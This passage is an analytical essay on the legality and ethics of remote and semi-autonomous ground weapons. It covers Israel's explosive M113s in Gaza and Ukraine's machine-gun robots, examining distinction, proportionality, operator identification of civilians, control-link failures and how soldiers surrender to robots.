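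Whether the attack complied with the principle of distinction depends on what the army was attacking. If Hamas had mined the road or rigged the Badawis' house, its bombs were military objects, and the house could have become a lawful target. If the army only wanted a clear view or an empty district, the house was probably a civilian object. The law presumes that a home is civilian in case of doubt, and a belief that nearly every building contains a trap is not evidence that this one did. Netanyahu was speaking of evacuated areas, but the Badawis, by their own account, were still there. A family could live beside a hidden bomb without knowing it, but their presence should have made the army less confident that the house was rigged.

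Proportionality covers damage to homes as well as deaths, so the attack could have been unlawful even though the whole family escaped. That harm has to be weighed against the military advantage, and clearing a mined street would have protected the troops about to use it. Badawi heard heavy gunfire, which suggests that Israeli troops or Hamas fighters were close. But ACLED recorded only about a dozen armed clashes that month and thought Hamas had probably moved many of its remaining fighters south. Nobody outside the army can say how large the military advantage was without knowing what the target was.

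The case against the army is strongest on precautions. An attacker must verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm where feasible, and give an effective warning unless circumstances don't permit one. A general order to leave the city is a warning of a kind, but people who stay keep their protection. With at least 600,000 still there, the army could not assume that any house was empty. It also had to consider people well beyond the house, since fragments can fly hundreds of metres.

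The army could have used less explosive. Cutting a three-tonne load to 375 kilograms would halve the distance at which it causes a given level of damage. The smaller charge would also set off fewer traps, so soldiers would need more charges and more time. But according to ACLED, the army already had smaller robots for carrying charges into alleys and buildings. If Badawi's account is accurate, and no urgent danger or hidden military target explains the size of the charge, the attack probably broke the duty to take precautions. His account does not establish whether the army checked the house first, by drone or other means.

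Whether these attacks are lawful does not depend on how autonomous the vehicle is. Suppose a person drives the M113, watches the video and presses the button. The attack could be lawful if the houses are empty and fighters have mined the road, but not if there are no mines and a family is hiding in a basement. The operator has full control in both cases, but may not know which one applies because the vehicle's cameras show the road and not the basement.

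The soldiers on Dawla Street apparently had about five minutes between explosions, whereas the supervisor of an automatic gun may have two seconds to veto a shot. Five minutes is long enough to call off the next vehicle, but only if somebody is looking for civilians and has the authority to stop it.

Euro-Med Monitor argues that the explosive vehicles are illegal wherever the army uses them, because nobody can direct them at a military target or limit their effects. That claim is too broad, since an operator can put an M113 within a few metres of a chosen spot and the army decides how much explosive it carries. Using one against an isolated bunker could be lawful. The group's objection to setting off tonnes of explosives among houses that nobody has checked is much stronger.

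### Whose risk the robots reduce

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument for unmanned weapons in *Moral Predators* (2010), an article about drones. He held that a commander may not expose a subordinate to a deadly risk that does nothing to achieve the mission, and so has a duty to send a machine if it can do the job as well as a soldier. He limited this duty to just missions and to machines that do not make the army worse at fighting justly, for instance by making it less able to spare civilians.

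The Panda fits this argument well because it has the same blade and does the same work as an ordinary D9, but without a driver in the cab. If demolishing a particular wall is justified, it is hard to see why anybody should risk death to do it, though removing the driver does not itself make the demolition justified.

The explosive M113 is a different case because it doesn't replace a soldier doing the same job. Without it, engineers might search a street house by house and destroy each trap with a small charge. That is slow and very dangerous for them, but it leaves more of the street standing and gives them a chance to find a family in a basement. The M113 removes the danger to the engineers by destroying the houses around the trap, so it doesn't meet Strawser's condition about civilians.

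Invented numbers show how the risk can move. Suppose that twelve engineers would each face a one percent chance of death in clearing a street of 20 houses. The expected loss is 0.12 soldiers. Now suppose that an M113 would destroy all 20 houses, that each has a three percent chance of still holding a family of five, and that half the people inside would die. The expected loss is

$$20 \times 0.03 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 1.5$$

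civilians. To bring that down to 0.12, the army would have to be so sure of the evacuation that only about one house in 400 was still occupied. An army that does check that thoroughly has a good defence, at least as far as lives are concerned.

Israeli thinkers have long disagreed about how to compare the two kinds of loss. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that the state's duty to protect him comes before its duty to civilians in territory it doesn't control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009) that soldiers must accept some risk to avoid killing civilians, and should take the same care whichever side the civilians belong to. Their test for Dawla Street is whether the army would have set off the same charge, after the same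 warnings and checks, if Israeli families might have been in the houses, which is very hard to believe.

Defenders of the tactic can answer that Hamas chose to fight among homes and that the army told people to leave. The military historian Danny Orbach told Reuters that tunnels and booby traps made demolitions necessary. He added that the army had been underprepared for such complex fighting and had concluded that it could not fight without destroying every building above ground. Hamas shares the blame if it put bombs in houses, but one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to the people who live there. Orbach's explanation also counts partly against the army, since it is unfair for residents to lose their homes because the army was underprepared.

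The duty to spare soldiers also applies to fewer of these explosions than it first appears. A security source told Reuters that the army used more M113s partly because the United States had paused deliveries of Mark 84 bombs, over concern about their use in residential areas. Soldiers quoted in +972 Magazine called the M113 a cheaper way to hit streets and buildings that the air force would previously have bombed. A pilot dropping a bomb on Gaza runs little risk, so where the M113 replaced an air strike, it saved money and scarce bombs but few if any Israeli lives. It also did nothing to address the American concern about explosions of that size among homes.

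## Machine-gun robots in Ukraine

The operator of a machine-gun robot aims at people and has to know who they are, whereas a soldier who detonates an explosive M113 in Gaza aims at a street or a house. Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale than Russia, and its best-known armed model is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Software helps the Droid's operator find people and aim at them, but in the published accounts of its battles, a soldier fires the gun. Those battles took place where most residents had left, so they provide little evidence of how well an operator could tell fighters from civilians in a crowded city.

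### What the Droid does by itself

The Kyiv company DevDroid makes the Droid, a tracked robot armed with a 12.7-millimetre Browning machine gun. *Droid TW-12.7*, a data sheet from the state arms exporter SpetsTechnoExport, lists a firing range of one kilometre and a top speed of seven kilometres an hour. At that speed, the robot takes almost nine minutes to travel the length of its firing range, and enemy drones can attack it throughout. The standard control link is radio, but buyers can add Starlink, a mobile-phone (LTE) connection or a mesh network, in which several radios relay the signal. The robot costs between $26,000 and $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

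DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, described the search software in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. The system has a daytime camera, a wide-angle camera and a thermal camera. In one mode, the software alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves, and in another it looks specifically for people. This automates much of the search, but the operator still has to identify the people it detects.

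It is less clear how much of the aiming the software does. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot*, quotes the ministry as saying that additional equipment detects, recognises and tracks targets "in an autonomous mode", and that a ballistic calculator improves accuracy. The exporter's sheet lists "manual and AI-assisted automatic targeting". Either phrase could describe a gun that stays on a person the operator has picked, or a gun that picks people itself. Descriptions of a related robot, the Zmiy Droid 12.7, which Ukraine adopted in January 2026, are similarly ambiguous. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Enabled Zmiy Droid 12.7 Combat Robot in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the robot's weapon station as capable of "automatic target acquisition and tracking".

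The evidence suggests that the operator, rather than the robot, decides when to fire. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Ministry of Defence has codified the Droid TW 12.7* describes a robot that a person operates remotely with a tablet, and soldiers who have used it say the operator receives a warning and then opens fire. An older article, StrategyPage's *DevDroid Enhanced Weapons* (2024), reports that the operator of an earlier DevDroid turret "can cancel a decision to open fire", which sounds like a veto over a machine's choice. But the article also says that the operator fires, so the wording may just be imprecise.

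On this evidence, the Droid is tele-operated when the operator aims by hand, and a semi-autonomous weapon when software tracks a person the operator has chosen. As crews use it, a person identifies the target, decides whether to shoot, and fires in both modes. The data sheet doesn't specify whether anything in the hardware would stop the gun from firing without a command, or what the gun does if the link fails.

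### The forest near Lyptsi

In December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, and sent machines ahead of its infantry. Its spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said on television that dozens of robotic and unmanned machines had taken part, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The brigade has kept secret the exact number of machines and how many were ground robots.

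People did nearly all the important work in one robot-only assault. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer with the call sign Shuhai recalls that five to seven people began the planning and more joined for rehearsals. They mapped routes from detailed aerial images and updated them almost daily, because one rainstorm could make a route impassable. During the attack, all the operators stayed in constant contact. A robot with a machine-gun turret opened fire, and another drove an explosive charge up to the Russian position in dense forest and blew up. The explosion knocked down enough trees for the drones overhead to see the rest of the position.

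The brigade said Russian fire destroyed none of the machines, although one ground robot got stuck and the turret bogged down on its way back. Infantry then attacked and took the position. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* reports that The Wall Street Journal watched footage, supplied by Ukraine, of what was probably the same battle. In the footage, a Russian drone nearly destroyed a ground robot, which fired back with its machine gun. The brigade told the Journal that its soldiers found Russian bodies when they entered the position.

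Hnidyi, reporting for Reuters, could not verify the claim that this was the war's first documented ground assault by machines alone, but wrote that the brigade had released footage of the attack. A year later, however, Axe (2025) wrote in *One Robot Detonates, Another Fires Grenades* that none was public. The robots broke up the defence, but infantry still had to occupy the ground. Their new foothold is a more useful measure of the result than the claim to be first, though it too rests on the brigade's word.

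### Forty-five days at a crossroads

In the autumn of 2025, a single Droid from NC13, a robot company of the 3rd Assault Brigade, guarded a road junction in a village that Russian troops kept trying to advance through. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the armed forces' own news agency, ArmyInform, reported that the robot was on combat duty for 45 consecutive days, stopped every attempt to break through and spared the defenders any losses.

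The robot did not stay at the junction continuously for six weeks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* reports that the operator sent it out each morning, and The Insider's *Robots in arms* adds that the crew brought it back each evening. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, gave a different account in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, saying that the Droid moved between several positions as a local command post requested and left every two days for about four hours of maintenance. A robot that returned every evening would hardly need a separate trip every two days, so the routine may have changed during the mission. If the robot was away at night, something else was guarding the junction then.

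Aerial drones did most of the surveillance, watching continuously and reporting movement. Once somebody had confirmed a threat, the operator, about ten kilometres away, received a signal and opened fire, as officials of the Third Army Corps explained in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). That distance is twice the working radius on the exporter's data sheet, so the crew presumably used Starlink or another added communications link.

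This arrangement has an advantage over a robot working alone, because a drone overhead can follow a group for several minutes and show where it came from. But the person who fires may be relying on somebody else's identification. If an observer reports "two soldiers at the crossing" and the operator sees two shapes there, the operator can check that the shapes are in the right place, but perhaps not that they are soldiers. The officials did not explain who confirmed the threats or whether the operator could see the drone's video.

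Everything known about the mission comes from the unit and its superiors. Zinkevych first described it in an interview with DevDroid, which had a commercial interest in promoting its robot. A video that the corps released in December shows the Droid firing at something outside the frame. The date is also unclear. The corps later placed the mission in the summer, which is hard to square with Zinkevych's statement that his company dates from September. Business Insider placed it in December, although the story was already in the press by mid-November.

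Even so, the basic claim is believable. A heavy machine gun covering a junction, with drones to warn its operator, is a sound defence whether or not a soldier sits behind it. The unit claimed "several fire missions" in six weeks, a modest number that suggests the robot spent most of its time waiting.

### Two houses near Dobropillia

In July 2026, the 33rd Assault Regiment used Droids to attack five Russian soldiers who had slipped through the Ukrainian lines and hidden in small buildings north of Dobropillia, in Donetsk region. The regiment's video shows two ground robots with machine guns attacking two houses while aerial drones support them, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground FPV drones launch assault at Russian position* (2026). There were three aerial drones by Noone's count. No Ukrainian infantry took part, and the regiment reported that all five Russians died.

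The machine guns mainly kept the soldiers pinned down. Razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot* reports that the Droids advanced first and opened fire, then a heavy bomber drone and a small explosive drone finished off the position. Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns* also reports that the regiment used several types of unmanned system at once.

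With this many machines, stopping, the sixth function in a use of force, becomes a group task. If a man had come out with his hands up, one operator might have seen him while another was steering an explosive drone towards the door. Everybody would have had to hear the order to stop, and the pilot would have needed time to turn the drone away. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots elsewhere, so a surrender was possible here too. In its brief statement, the regiment celebrated the deaths of the "occupiers" and did not mention whether anybody had offered them a chance to surrender.

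The video is good evidence that the robots drove up to the houses and fired. It is weaker evidence for the number of dead, because the regiment edited it from its own drones' footage and the soldiers were indoors. It also can't show how the regiment knew that the five men were the only people in the two houses. The regiment may have watched them go in by drone, but that wouldn't rule out a resident in the cellar.

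### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The largest of these attacks failed, at least according to the Russians. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists them:

- 18 robots, each with two AT-4 anti-tank launchers;
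- eight robots that carried explosives up to the target;
- two robots with automatic grenade launchers.

None of the robots had a machine gun. An AT-4 fires a single rocket, so the 18 robots that made up most of the force had 36 shots between them.

The channels claimed that small attack drones and dropped munitions stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also judged that the Russian drones had won. Both the number of robots and the result come from the side that faced them, whereas the accounts in the other three cases come from the side that used them. The Russians had reason to inflate the number of machines they had beaten. But the channels also called the attack a worrying development and, according to 24 Канал, the largest battle with ground robots ever caught on video. They had little apparent reason to invent such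 claims about an enemy.

The reports do not give the number of people who controlled the robots. If each robot had its own driver, the attack needed 28 drivers, as well as drone pilots, planners and mechanics. A much smaller operation against ten Russian soldiers in the city of Kupiansk in February 2026 took dozens of people, according to the unit quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots*.

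Ukraine lost no infantry in the failed attack. The Ukrainian state pays about $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed, enough by The Insider's estimate to buy and deploy around 35 robots. Even at the price of a Droid, 28 robots would cost about $770,000, a little more than two such payments. A commander who can lose a whole attacking force for that sum will try attacks that nobody would order infantry to make. When the target is a trench, this saves lives on the attacking side. It could also lead to more attacks on occupied buildings that soldiers would otherwise have left alone.

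### How much of this is combat

Ukraine's ground robots rarely carry out armed assaults. They completed 25,143 missions in August 2026, more than three times as many as in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of those missions delivered supplies or brought back the wounded. The article reports "dozens" of assaults by robots with gun turrets so far. Even a hundred would be less than 0.1% of the 111,377 missions that robots completed in the first eight months of the year.

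Figures from Major Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer in the army's unmanned systems command, seem to conflict with this. He told The Insider that 47 percent of missions were supply and evacuation, about 25 percent were engineering work, and the rest were combat and special tasks. That leaves about 28 percent, or about 7,000 missions in a month like August. Both figures can be right if "combat and special tasks" includes scouting, jamming, launching drones and guarding junctions as well as assaults, but neither measures how often a robot fired at a person.

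Supply remained the robots' main job even during the Third Army Corps' successful offensive near Lyman in September and October 2026, which retook more than 176 square kilometres. Zinkevych said robots had taken over up to 80 percent of supply work and 90 percent of the evacuation of wounded, according to 24 Канал.

Russia has armed ground robots too. Its most common model, the tracked Courier, can carry a machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher. In December 2025, Russia claimed an all-robot assault of its own in the Zaporizhzhia region. By its account, one robot exploded, a Courier fired grenades at the surviving Ukrainians, and another Courier laid mines against a counterattack. Axe reported that no footage was public, so the claim has even less support than the brigade's account of Lyptsi.

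The size of the Russian fleet is hard to judge. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counts 968 Russian ground robots hit between January and March 2026, and 511 in August. But two websites that count vehicle losses from published photographs and videos had found only 71 Russian robots knocked out by 1 April, compared with 207 Ukrainian ones. Many hits never appear online, and a robot struck by a drone may still work, but the gap is wide enough to treat the official total with caution. The websites' counts are better for comparing the two armies because they apply the same method to both.

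### When the link drops

A robot that loses its control link can stop, drive back or carry on by itself. Stopping is the easiest to build, but it leaves an expensive vehicle with a working machine gun in front of the enemy. Driving back takes software that can steer over craters and mud, terrain that Noone says is difficult even for the latest machine-vision systems. Carrying on may mean only finishing the journey or shooting at whoever appears.

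In February 2026, Starlink blocked the terminals that Russian forces were using, and most units had to go back to radio. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone research centre, admitted that robots then regularly lost their signal in any low-lying ground. The Insider reports that some operators have to stay close to their robots, which exposes them to the danger that the robots were supposed to remove.

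Ukraine depends on Starlink just as heavily. According to Noone, Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it. The Lowy Institute points out that Ukrainian crews therefore also need radio backups and airborne relays, but the military expert Kyrylo Mykhailov told The Insider that interceptor drones can shoot down such relays. After the defeat near Lyman, 24 Канал's report argued that ground robots need either fibre-optic control or some artificial intelligence.

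Work on the second option is well under way. 24 Канал reports that the Third Army Corps has developed a tactic called Griffon, in which heavy drones set ground robots down more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and the robots travel to their assigned targets by themselves. DevDroid advertises that the Droid can plot its own course. The unit that fought in Kupiansk is developing AI-assisted control. Land-warfare researcher Robert Tollast told Noone that a lost link might lead to fully autonomous robots, and that the Ukrainians will "probably crack the problem at scale".

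Ukrainian commanders insist that a person will still decide when to shoot. One official told Washington Technology that a soldier must control and coordinate everything in war. In the same article, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska said that letting robots decide to kill would be very dangerous where Ukrainian forces are fighting, because children and elderly people still live there.

There is no contradiction as long as the new software only drives the robot. A robot can find its own way home with its gun locked, much as American policy forbids semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets when a link fails. A robot on guard is the hard case. Suppose its link fails for five percent of the day. If the failures are random, the gun has a one in 20 chance of being locked when an attack comes. But attackers choose when to come, and if they jam the link first, the gun will be locked every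 time. The commander who ordered the lock will then face strong pressure to remove it.

A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, so it would relieve much of the pressure to let the robot fire autonomously. The cable's limited range matters little for a robot that hardly moves from a junction, though the crew has to reconnect it after bringing the robot back for maintenance. A second robot on a different link would also help. These measures take money and labour, but they keep a person in charge of the gun, and an army should try them all before it accepts that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomous fire.

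Better links would not relieve another pressure, the shortage of operators. An official of the Third Army Corps said that planning and carrying out a mission with a ground robot is much harder than flying a drone, and that drone pilots can't simply switch to ground robots. According to Washington Technology, one soldier may eventually control several robots on different missions. As with the unmanned bulldozers, each robot would get less of the soldier's attention, and software would have to do more of the work.

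### Who is in the building

A thermal camera shows a person at night as a warm shape, without the colours of a uniform and usually without a recognisable face. It cannot see through walls or ordinary window glass. The operator of a robot outside a house can therefore see only people at an open door or window, or in the yard. Anything else the operator knows about the house must come from another source, such as drone footage of soldiers going in, an intercepted radio message or a neighbour.

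Distance makes it harder. Poritskyi told Militarnyi that the thermal camera detects people at 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather. The Defence Ministry's figure for night-time is higher, at up to a kilometre. But detecting a person means only noticing that somebody is there. By the Johnson criteria, an old rule of thumb in night-vision engineering, identifying a target takes about 6.4 times as much detail as detecting it. With the same lens, the distance shrinks by the same factor:

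$$R_{\text{identify}} \approx \frac{R_{\text{detect}}}{6.4} = \frac{650\ \text{m}}{6.4} \approx 100\ \text{m}.$$

This is a rough estimate, and an operator can also learn something from how a person moves. But the gun has a range of a kilometre, so at night the Droid can hit people about ten times as far away as an operator could identify them through its own thermal camera.

Software does not close this gap. StrategyPage reported that DevDroid's earlier turret could tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one. If so, it would help prevent Ukrainians from shooting each other, but software that only distinguishes between two armies has no category for residents. DevDroid also trained its newer system on combat footage, which presumably shows many soldiers and few civilians.

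In a deserted village, operators can fill the gap with what they know about the place. If nearly everybody left months ago, a figure at the crossroads is probably a soldier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of soldiers look armed on a thermal image and so do five percent of civilians, because they are carrying a spade or a stick. Seeing an armed-looking figure then multiplies the odds that it is a soldier by 16. The effect depends on who is around:

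| | Odds of a soldier before looking | Odds after seeing an armed-looking figure | Chance that the figure is a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied village, 19 in 20 people are soldiers | 19 to 1 | 304 to 1 | 0.3% |
| Inhabited district, 1 in 20 people is a soldier | 1 to 19 | 16 to 19 | 54% |

The camera and the operator are the same in both rows. A crew with an excellent record at the crossroads could still shoot more civilians than soldiers if it trusted the same image in an inhabited district.

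Civilians remain even in largely emptied areas near the front. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes destroyed and deserted villages near the front in Kharkiv region. But Gwara Media reported that police in that region had used a ground robot to bring civilians out of a dangerous area only three months earlier. The Insider describes paratroopers leading an elderly woman out of Dobropillia, the town just south of the houses that the 33rd Regiment attacked. In the Lyman sector, the Third Army Corps rescued four elderly villagers, one of them wounded, from between the lines.

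The most telling rescue involved the 3rd Assault Brigade, whose Droid had guarded the village junction. A drone spotted a 77-year-old woman who had left her village on crutches and fallen beside the road. The brigade and another unit sent a robot with "Grandma, get in!" written on it to fetch her. On a thermal image from several hundred metres away, a crutch could easily be mistaken for a rifle. The drone crew still recognised her as a civilian, which suggests a good aerial view and some patience can make up for much of what a ground robot's camera misses. The rescue also shows why a robot that fired at every moving person near the front would be dangerous even in a village everyone believed to be empty.

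The 33rd Regiment had no infantry near the two houses, so unless the Russians were about to attack or escape, it could probably have watched for signs of residents before opening fire. It may have done so. This ability to wait is the best reason to think that remote weapons could make fighting among civilians less deadly.

The operation in Kupiansk came closer to urban combat than the four actions did. According to Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*, the robots killed ten Russians holding a position in the city. The unit used robots with guns and robots loaded with hundreds of kilograms of explosives. As with the M113s in Gaza, a charge of that size could kill people in a cellar that the robot's cameras can't show.

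## Soldiers who surrender to robots

Ukraine has also taken prisoners using explosive ground robots. In July 2025, it announced that two Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered as a robot approached to blow up their dugout for the second time. Soldiers had already surrendered to an unmanned machine in 1991, when Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti island of Failaka waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone that was directing a battleship's guns. But the robot at the dugout was itself the bomb, and its operator had to notice the offer of surrender in time to stop the attack.

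### A cardboard sign at a dugout

The attackers belonged to NC13, the unit whose machine-gun robot later guarded a village junction. Neighbouring units had already attacked the position, a fortified line of trees, twice without success, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. The fullest account of the third attempt is in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, which draws on a filmed interview with the operators:

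1. A small attack drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines hit the entrance of the dugout. The mines held 21 to 22.5 kilograms of TNT, nearly 50 times the weight of the charge that killed Micah Johnson in Dallas.
2. The dugout was still partly standing, so the operators received an order to hit it again, and a second robot moved in.
3. Two surviving soldiers held out a piece of cardboard on which they had written, in Russian, "We want to surrender".
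4. An officer flew a Mavic, a small commercial camera drone, down to them and showed them with its movements where to go. They followed it towards the Ukrainian lines and lay down on the ground.
5. Ukrainian infantry, who had been waiting to clear the position after the strike, occupied the treeline in about 15 minutes.

One of the operators said, "You could say, not a single shot was fired," but that is true only of the last step, when the infantry walked in. The brigade's July 2025 post, translated in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't*, begins with attacks by explosive drones and robots and refers to the "occupiers who survived". The wording implies that others died, but the brigade has not published a number.

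The capture became world news nine months later. In a speech to arms makers on 13 April 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war (President of Ukraine, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace*, 2026). He gave no date, place or number of prisoners, and some journalists guessed that he meant a different battle. The Third Army Corps then confirmed that he was describing NC13's operation, according to dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault*. Its retelling differs from the first account in some details, and an August 2025 column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A drone lab on the front lines*, differs in nearly all of them.

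| Account | Attack before the surrender | Prisoners | How they surrendered | Infantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, in Euromaidan Press | attack drone and a robot with three mines | 2 | cardboard sign | waited, then occupied the treeline |
| Army corps, in dev.ua | first of four robots, each with 30 kg of explosive | 2 | sign shown to a drone and to the robot's camera | occupied the area in 15 to 20 minutes |
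| The Philadelphia Inquirer | attack drone and a rocket from a robot | 17 | hands up, after the robot broadcast "Surrender or die" | waited to receive the prisoners |
| President of Ukraine | not described | not given | not described | "without infantry" |

The version with two prisoners is the most reliable, because the brigade's video shows the explosion, the sign and the men lying down. However, the brigade edited the video, which does not give the date of the attack. The columnist had visited the brigade in June, before the capture, and may have heard about a different incident or an embellished one. Zelensky's phrase "without infantry" fits the attack on the dugout but not the capture of the position, which soldiers had to occupy. According to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security service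 officer, thought it was probably a small, secondary position, though he also saw signs of a significant shift.

The unit's claim that its robots have saved 6,000 lives is also generous. Its commander, Zinkevych, explained to Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that this is the number of people the robots replaced. He said that destroying a dugout would take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sends two explosive robots instead. Most of the soldiers the robots replaced would presumably have survived.

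### Hunger and encirclement in Operation Vivaldi

A much larger surrender came in September 2026, during Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps' offensive near Lyman. Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in the operation's third phase. Robots featured heavily in news of the offensive, which can give the impression that the soldiers surrendered to them.

The corps' own chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, gave a different explanation in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). He said the Russians were completely surrounded, and their commanders had left them without food or water while assuring them that they were safely behind their own lines. Whole units came out together with their officers. In a video that 24 Канал describes, a captured naval officer says they had no medicine for the wounded and ate bark and grass. Another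 prisoner says one man died of dehydration. Prisoners on camera with their captors aren't speaking freely, but the details are specific and match Horbatenko's account.

Robots may have contributed indirectly to the surrenders. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*, Zinkevych described the first use of the Griffon tactic, in which heavy drones drop robots. Russian fire destroyed the first two robots, but later that day two more reached a place where Russian soldiers rested and blew it up. He put the tactic's success rate at about 80 percent and said the attacks caused panic and led Russian commanders to forbid movement along certain routes. If he is right, the robots helped to starve the units that surrendered. But aerial drones, crewed aircraft and infantry were cutting the same routes, and no published evidence separates the robots'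 effect from theirs.

The corps' video of the surrender shows dozens of men walking through a forest in single file with Ukrainian soldiers guarding them. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reported that CNN could not verify the video or Ukraine's claims. However, prominent Russian military bloggers were demanding explanations for the surrenders, so something of the kind probably happened. The size of the territorial gain is also uncertain. The corps' total of 176 square kilometres includes 75 that it described as "cleared" rather than liberated. Without them the total is 101, much closer to the figure of about 88 in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026).

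Vivaldi is therefore poor evidence that soldiers will surrender to machines. The soldiers were starving and surrounded, and soldiers in that position surrendered long before robots existed.

### What counts as a surrender

Ukraine and Russia have both joined Additional Protocol I. Its Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. Fighters who surrender must express that intention clearly, and wounded fighters are protected only if they cannot defend themselves. Anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape loses the protection. Article 40 bans the denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. If the robot in the newspaper column really broadcast "Surrender or die", the message was lawful, because it offered the soldiers a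 way to live. On the usual reading, an attacker must respect a surrender but doesn't have to invite one.

The treaty does not specify how to surrender. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) draws a three-part test from the practice of states. The person must perform a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight. It must be reasonable in the circumstances to expect the enemy to discern the offer. The person must then submit unconditionally to the captor's authority.

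The cardboard sign was plainly a positive act. But soldiers who want to surrender to a robot have to guess what its operator can see or hear. An infantryman can answer them if they shout in the dark, but the operator of a robot without a microphone or loudspeaker can't hear them or tell them to come out. In the winter of 2026, a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit was searching the houses and cellars of a settlement when a group of Russians opened fire and killed one of the unit's men. The unit's platoon commander told 24 Канал that drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun then fired on the Russians for five to seven minutes, until they screamed that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian scouts were close enough to talk to them and took four or five prisoners, but the shouting might have achieved nothing if only machines had been nearby.

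Surrendering also takes time. A robot moving at seven kilometres an hour covers the last 20 metres to a dugout in about ten seconds, which is hardly enough time to write a message. According to the corps, the second robot stopped in front of the entrance, and that pause may have saved the two men. Another Vivaldi tactic leaves less time for a pause. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) describes robots with two grenade launchers each that attacked Russian positions and then blew up inside the shelters. Soldiers inside could have surrendered only between the last grenade and the robot's arrival, and only if the operator was still watching for a surrender.

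Whether the operator can discern the offer depends largely on the camera. A lens with a viewing angle $\theta$ shows a strip of width

$$w = 2d\tan(\theta/2)$$

at distance $d$. At five metres, a wide lens of 60 degrees shows nearly six metres, enough for a whole man and the people beside him. Zoomed in to ten degrees, the same camera shows less than 90 centimetres. An operator aiming at a man's chest might then not see his raised hands, or the friend next to him with a white cloth. At the dugout, a drone overhead supplied the wider view. Inside a building, the robot's camera may be the only one.

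The legal test is what the attacker should have recognised, so a narrow view can excuse an honest mistake, but it shouldn't excuse an army that chose that view. An army shouldn't be able to reduce its duties by buying worse equipment, so "the operator couldn't see" is a weak defence if a wider lens, a microphone or a second camera was available and the commander sent the robot into an occupied building without it.

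Accepting a surrender is what a robot does worst. In February 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, because its crew could not take them into custody, and the crew killed them. A ground robot cannot search a prisoner or tie their hands either, but the two Russians in 2025 still managed to surrender by following the drone to a place where soldiers could take over. Ukraine had prepared for this. According to 404 Media, its "I Want to Live" programme lets Russian soldiers arrange a surrender by text message, wait for a drone and follow it with their hands up. Both sides therefore know in advance what each movement means.

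A long walk without guards is still dangerous. Horbatenko said that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering. A prisoner who dives into a ditch to avoid Russian fire could look, from above, like he is trying to escape, and an escape attempt would end his protection. The operator should give him the benefit of the doubt, since a man running away from a camera drone threatens nobody nearby. Being unable to collect prisoners doesn't permit the attackers to kill them. If a force captures people in unusual conditions and can't evacuate them, Article 41 requires it to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety.

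A robot makes it easier to accept a surrender because its operator does not have to fear that the surrendering soldier is holding a grenade.

### How people read a machine's intentions

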